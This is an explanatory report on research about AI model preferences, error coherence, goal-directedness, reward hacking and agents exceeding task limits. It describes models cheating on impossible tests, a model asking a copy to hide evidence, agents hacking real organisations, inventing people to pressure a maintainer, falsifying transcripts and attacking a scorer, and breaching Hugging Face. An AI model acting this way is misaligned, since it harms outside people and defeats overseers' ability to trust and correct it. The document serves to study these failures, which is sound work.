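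Averaging over different orderings of the options is a reasonable way to find a model's overall ranking, but it hides how much the model's choices depend on the order. This matters because an agent shopping for someone sees the products in only one order. If that order affects its choice, whoever arranges the list can influence what it buys.

GPT-4o may not have been indifferent, either. If it would still answer "A" in both orders at $3,001 and at $4,000, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. The example has only three amounts, too few to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

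Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing the questions within long software logs. The resulting rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were strongly correlated with the originals. This is good evidence that the rankings do not depend on one prompt, but even with a strong correlation across hundreds of outcomes, individual answers could still change, especially between outcomes of similar value.

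*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises a more basic problem by finding that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one does. In its experiments, open-weight models compare pairs of items involving populations, half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, with each pair presented in four wordings and both orders. A model that draws on several rankings would resemble Bales's company board, where each member is consistent but the majority's preferences are circular. A single utility function could then predict the model's choices fairly well on average and still be wrong about its choice in a particular conversation.

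### Tests borrowed from economics

Economists have long tested people's rationality with gambles, budgets and delayed payments. Researchers now give models similar tests, such as STEER, which Raman and colleagues published in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues cite STEER among several studies in which models chose rationally in small, constrained tasks, but object that such studies cover only a narrow range of choices, such as a few ways to divide a budget.

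Their own experiments included gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gap between the utility a model assigned to a gamble and the gamble's expected utility was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the question didn't give the probabilities and the model had to estimate them, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

The experiment on delayed payments is harder to reconcile with that. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in one to 60 months. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve described their choices better and an exponential one described them worse. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that a hyperbolic curve gives a lot of weight to the distant future, but it also produces a well-known inconsistency. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the delay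 in months. It values $1,400 next month at $933, so it would rather have $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,400 at about $187 and the $1,000 at about $143, so it would rather wait for the $1,400. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000, and a trader could charge it a fee each time it switched.

People discount the future in much the same way, so the models may have learned this from human writing. In this experiment, greater capability brought models closer to a human inconsistency instead of removing it. The main analysis excluded any model whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so it can't show how common such models are.

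Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Buchanan and Foster in which every model avoided risk in economic settings, some much more strongly than others. Avoiding risk can be rational, because an agent can maximise expected utility and still turn down a fair bet if each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before.

### Steady errors and erratic ones

A questionnaire that asks for one letter can't show how a model behaves over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and examined how they went wrong. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They split each model's error into two parts:

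$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Suppose a system has to keep a reservoir at 100 cm. If it sets the level at 110 cm every time, its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 100. If it sets the level at 90 cm half the time and 110 cm the other half, its average is right, but its variance is 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of this split for probabilities.

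The two kinds of error call for different remedies. Averaging ten independent decisions would cut the erratic system's error from 100 to 10 but wouldn't reduce the steady system's error. Errors in the same direction can also build on one another, for example if an agent with a wrong goal spends weeks gathering resources for it. An erratic agent is more likely to undo its own work, but it can still cause an accident, and averaging won't help if its first decision does irreversible damage, such as flooding a town.

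Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When a task led a model to reason for longer or take more actions, a larger share of its error came from variance. Harder tasks need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more erratic.

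Asking models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error from variance for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra reasoning let them correct mistakes.

The results for larger models were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The share of errors that came from variance fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

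Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He points out that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also objects that the measure would rate a nearly perfect system as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were erratic. If a reservoir system improved so that its squared bias fell from 100 to 1 and its variance from 100 to 9, its total error would fall from 200 to 10, but its error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 90%, even though it had not become a worse planner.

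In a reply made on their behalf, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. For some questions, a short argument might plausibly support only one answer, while a long argument could support any of four answers. Longer attempts at these questions would then give more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question can't rule this out.

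The most serious limit on the conclusion is the choice of tasks. They had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing, so the experiments weren't designed to detect a misdirected objective caused by bad specification. Suppose the reservoir's designers had mistakenly rewarded its controller for a level of 105 cm. This would add 25 to the controller's error however skilled it became. If it learned that target perfectly and reduced its variance from 100 to 1, the share of its error from variance would fall from 80% to about 4%. Hägele and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and worry that errors from bad specification would come to dominate as models improve.

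In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers to short questions, which reduces the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure, so the two sets of findings are compatible. A model could have a very consistent average ranking and still behave differently each time it attempts a long task. A superintelligent agent would need to be consistent in both ways, and so far the evidence for consistency on long, hard tasks is weaker.

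### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can know how to do something and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use the available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares a model's actual result with the result it should be able to get:

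$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The score is meant to separate effort from ability, so it compares the model's results with what its measuring skill should allow. Suppose towers built at random average 15 cm, and a separate test of the model's measuring shows that it should average 17 cm. If it averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm gain. A model that is worse at measuring, and could average only 16 cm, scores 1 if it achieves that.

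The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with one per block and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat.

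This is a clear example of a gap between knowing the means and taking them. However, a person in a hurry might also measure once, and developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues measured commitment only to the goal in the prompt, so a low score could mean that a model was balancing that goal against another. All the tasks involved stacking blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented replies from the environment, which made systematic testing difficult.

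Those models are now old, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more recent test. Researchers altered an agent's environment and looked for information about the goal in its internal activations. The agent coped well with instrumental goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. Its performance also depended on task difficulty, so consistent failure on a hard task might be due to a lack of ability rather than weak commitment to the goal.

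### From stated choices to action

The models in *Utility Engineering* made only hypothetical choices. Besides asking them to answer A or B, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these choices were hypothetical too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object to a study of this type, by Gu, Wang and Han, because its scenarios were also imaginary.

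Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. An agent that could choose which customers to help might therefore neglect those who most needed to hear bad news.

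These choices had consequences, but small ones, because only the task itself was at stake. An option's position on the page also strongly affected several models' choices, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. They mention another 2026 study of choices in action, by Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate consistency.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work for outcomes they had ranked highly. They told each model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. Sometimes the model had ranked this outcome highly, such as saving the lives of people from one country, and sometimes it had ranked it low. A panel of other language models then compared the work without knowing which outcome was on offer. An agent that wanted the highly ranked outcome and believed the offer would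 have reason to write better for it.

The work done for the highly ranked result won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but what the prize would fund still affected their work. When it would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers chose, so this training may affect behaviour more than the preferences that questionnaires find. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted a model's advice about donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks.

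Consistent answers to a questionnaire are evidence that a current model has a consistent way of answering, but poor evidence that it will make an effort to satisfy the preferences it reports. They can still give researchers a list of worrying preferences to look for in its actions. A superintelligent agent could pose a different problem, because answering a questionnaire is an action, and an agent that plans well would choose the answers that served its goals. If it expected its developers to retrain it for giving answers they disliked, it would have a reason to give the answers they wanted, whatever its goals were.

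## Experiments on capable models given flawed or conflicting objectives

Researchers can test whether competence makes a mistaken objective worse by giving weaker and stronger systems the same flawed objective and comparing the harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a study of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was for. They trained small agents in simulation to control traffic, manage an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient or play an Atari game. Each agent was trained to maximise a flawed proxy, then judged by a "true reward" that stood for what the designer wanted.

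### Small agents with flawed rewards

In one of the traffic tasks, the designer wants short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all ten to 25 miles an hour, the average is 25. If the tenth car stays on the ramp and the other nine do 30, the average is 27. The second outcome scores higher on the proxy, even though the tenth car never finishes its journey.

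Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies and varied the size of the agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly when the agents reached a certain size and switched to a different strategy. Tests on only the smaller agents would have given little warning of these sudden drops.

How often this happened depended on what was wrong with the proxy.

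| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| It covers the right things but gives them the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| It measures something different from what the designer wants | 4 | 3 |
| It measures the right thing in only some places | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are tiny, but they fit Thorstad's argument that a small error in the weights need not lead to disaster. Leaving something out or measuring the wrong thing was more often harmful.

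Besides size, an agent's capability can come from longer training, finer control over its actions, or better information. When an Atari agent trained for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. A traffic agent that could control its acceleration more finely got about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

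Whether all five cases count as harm is debatable. In the insulin task, larger agents did more to protect the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, and the true reward was based on cost. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. If an extra 50 units, costing $16, prevented a 1% chance of an emergency visit, they would save an expected $13.50. The patient would be $2.50 worse off, which many patients would gladly pay for the protection. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but their true reward was lower because early restrictions are unpopular. The traffic tasks are therefore better evidence that skill caused harm.

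Skill also helped in one case. Pan and colleagues rewarded Atari agents for surviving longer and shooting less, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they scored more points.

A designer could easily have approved most of these proxies, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in all but one of the environments, even for agents that went on to exploit the difference. Automatic detectors weren't reliable either. Pan and colleagues gave each detector a trusted agent for comparison and tested how often it ranked a faulty agent as more suspicious than a sound one. Every detector they tried did this less than 60% of the time on at least one task, where random guessing would achieve 50%.

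These agents knew nothing about the world beyond their simulations, so their behavior doesn't show whether a system that understood what its designers wanted would have acted differently. That question matters a lot for a superintelligent agent.

### Optimising against a reward model

Language models encode far more knowledge, but they also do worse when developers optimise too hard against a flawed score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models.

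They used two methods. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

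Here α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-*n*, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can calculate the effect of a wider search. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the original model's average true reward is 0.

| Answers compared (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward |
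|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Comparing about 150 answers gives the best result, and comparing 24 million is no better than taking the first one. These values of α and β are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula itself. They chose it after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

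Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model might learn to favor length and give higher scores even to answers that are far too long.

Once past the best point, a stronger search therefore did more harm with the same flawed proxy, but a larger language model did not. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between its proxy score and its true reward was almost the same. They compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

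Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so the true reward could rise further before it fell. More training data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how much. Developers can also collect new ratings during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final true reward. This resembles the regular revision of objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

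Penalising KL divergence did no better than stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted its judgements well. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so greater capability reduced one kind of error in this case.

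None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for a superintelligent agent, in which the model is powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues say that their models weren't that powerful, and that their formulas may break down for models that are.

### Tasks that can be passed only by cheating

By 2025, language models could look for faults in a test while taking it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit such faults. It took ordinary programming tasks and changed their tests to contradict the instructions. For example, a model might be asked to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but the test passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions fails this test, so a model can pass only by cheating.

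One set of tasks had 349 repairs to real software, and another had 103 harder single-file puzzles. Each task came in two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test expected the wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradicted each other, so no consistent program could pass both. The models were told not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

GPT-5, the most capable model in the experiment, cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

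The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting puzzles with looser wording, but on only 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%, so the more capable model followed the strict instructions better. On the conflicting repairs, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

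Ambiguous instructions may explain some of these results, but not the 54%, since the instructions in that case were clear. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, and it couldn't do both. A model that chose the tests may have misjudged which mattered more to the user.

The set-up also gave models no good way to finish. They had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and were told each time that their program had failed. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by asking a person to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have come from having no acceptable alternative. Real employers also set impossible tasks by mistake, and don't always provide an acceptable way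 to stop.

Zhong and colleagues count only successful cheats, so a high cheating rate can reflect skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 60 tasks out of 100, and the weaker one succeeds on 30 and the stronger one on 57. Their recorded cheating rates would be 30% and 57%, although they are equally willing to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, as we would expect if cheating takes some of the same skill as honest work. This makes the trend less alarming as evidence about what capable models are inclined to do, but users of the stronger model would still get almost twice as many programs that look finished and aren't.

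Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Checking the work with another language model was less dependable. The checkers caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the repairs, where the programs were longer and the models sometimes gave plausible reasons for their cheating.

In a 2024 study described by Zhong and colleagues, Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks that the models could pass by gaming the score. The models went on to game more complicated tasks, and sometimes altered their own reward function and training code. The study shows that such habits can carry over to new situations, but the researchers chose training tasks that invited gaming, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces these habits.

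### When cheating spoils the measurement

Cheating can also mislead evaluators about what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

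Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Someone who looked only at the raw scores would conclude that Sol could do almost seven weeks' work unaided, and might give it a project it couldn't finish.

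METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. But it didn't think Sol was far ahead of other leading models in ability, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. So something other than capability must explain part of the difference. It could be how OpenAI trained Sol, and METR adds that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

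METR found one thing about Sol's misconduct reassuring, which is that it was easy to see. If Sol had been hiding something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power, METR would expect some of that to have come to light too. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Sol already reasoned about the fact that METR was testing it, and in incidents that OpenAI reported, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

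### Agents that acted against outsiders

When an agent cheats on a programming task, the people harmed are usually those who set it. An agent can also harm uninvolved people while pursuing its task, and two tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced examples of this.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the first. In July 2026, AISI asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks and find a piece of hidden data. It let them use the real internet to download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by the agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs.

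| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm from the incident as a whole. But AISI says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

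The table isn't a precise comparison of the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and messages online for others to find, and later agents used them. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol's run also used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The five other models aren't ranked by ability, so their clean record can't show that weaker models are safer.

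The instructions were also incomplete. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't specify what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. The software developer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing filters.

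This is a fair criticism of how AISI ran the test, and AISI accepts much of it, but it doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Some went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to complete the task properly. A human security tester with the same instructions would also know, without being told, not to deceive a stranger who maintained software as a volunteer. AISI had assumed that a model's training made such an instruction unnecessary.

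The agents may have thought they were in an exercise. They were playing cybersecurity experts in a simulated network, and AISI found mixed evidence on whether they knew they were affecting real people. If they didn't know, their fault was closer to a factual mistake than to indifference. But if the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been just as badly off whether or not they knew.

The incident was also new for AISI. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covered AISI's first report on AI trends, published in December 2025. By then, AISI had seen early signs of the abilities a system would need to act on its own, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested.

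### Repeating the attack in a simulation

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's second test, which removed the risk to real people and compared three generations of OpenAI models. AISI gave the models a security task in a simulated environment, again with the filters off, and recorded how often they attacked software outside the task. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

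This is the most direct evidence from current systems that more capable models do more harm when given the same task. However, the figures again reflect both willingness and skill. If Sol and Astra each began such an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol completed a fifth of its attacks and Astra completed nearly all of its own, the results would be about 6% and 29% even though the two models were equally willing.

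Skill probably matters here. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a third AISI test, published in December, on a well-defended simulated network. This time the attack was the assigned task, so the result measures only ability. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. The gap in ability is clear, even though the network had no human defenders and a fault in it gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

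Astra may also have been more willing. AISI says Astra carried out unauthorised activities at a higher rate than the older models, including earlier steps such as creating fake identities. Even those steps take some skill, so the figures can't fully separate willingness from skill.

Astra behaved better in one respect, often asking for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Unlike in the off-switch game, no person was there to decide.

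Clearer instructions helped, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra sometimes justified this by saying that the attack wasn't dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report on the test, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

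The scenario was somewhat contrived. Punto Informatico reports that Astra proposed an unauthorised attack only after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that starts a task afresh might try the permitted methods for longer. AISI designed the situation to bring out this behaviour, so we can't use the 29.2% figure to estimate how often Astra would do the same in an office.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation could behave better than usual because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nobody will get hurt. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and bases this judgement partly on earlier incidents. The problem would be more serious with a superintelligent agent, which would presumably be much better at recognising tests.

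### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is an improvement on Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, described in Astra's system card, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra was also significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls in realistic tests of web browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

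Socket, a security company, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings about simulated attacks, which the system card did include. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its new model is safer, and it acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what we can learn from its results. Even so, a simulation of 54,000 ordinary tasks is probably a better guide to the model's behavior in everyday work than a hacking test with the filters off.

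The two sets of results are compatible because Astra could misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be more dangerous in the rare cases where it does. Suppose an older model starts an attack in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and completes a tenth of those attacks, while a newer model starts one in only 1 of every 1,000 tasks but completes half. Completed attacks then rise from 2 to 5 in every 10,000 tasks, although the newer model starts half as many. To bring completed attacks back down to 2, developers would have to reduce the attacks the newer model starts to 4 in every 10,000 tasks, a fifth of the older model's rate. For a superintelligent agent that completed every attack it started, they would have to reduce the rate to 2 in every 10,000, and each attack might do far more damage.

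## Incidents in which AI agents pursued a task beyond its limits

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would break the rules, and did not intend the attack.

Such incidents can have several causes at once. An agent may have a misdirected objective, misread a limit, or copy other agents. Its instructions may leave out a limit, or people may make mistakes in setting up the task. These causes call for different remedies. They also matter for predictions about superintelligent agents, because an agent that recognises a limit and crosses it anyway is more worrying than one that crosses a limit nobody mentioned.

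Two documents describe the Hugging Face attack in detail. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and fetch a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions rule out any other way of getting the flag.

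OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Impossible programming tasks had a similar effect on GPT-5, which cheated much less when it could hand the problem to a person.

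### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages and would see folders it created there. It made a folder whose name was a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were leaving messages this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

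The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, any of them could have submitted this flag and received full marks, because OpenAI checked only the flag. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to get past this nonexistent check.

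One agent with a large budget directed much of this work and gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they had to attack and tried to swap them in. Others looked for ways to interfere with the scoring or falsify their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain a falsified record of an action, although the ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests.

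Some experiments needed volunteers. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't tell the others what happens next. Agents near the end of their budgets therefore left behind small programs to report what the scorer did. In another experiment, the volunteer had to accept "permadeath", meaning it would almost certainly fail its own task if the experiment didn't work.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tasks that contained clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private files, and hundreds of others left their projects to join in. Before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of its servers, taken passwords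 and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. Most of them stopped running early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

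### Why the agents joined

These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could look for motives. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
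| Getting credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had more than one reason. Understanding the scorer was the main one for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records of other attempts was the main one for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

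The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much text to read, so they used Sol to sort the agents' reasons and had no time to check its work carefully. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

The agents' own statements are clearer evidence that they knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

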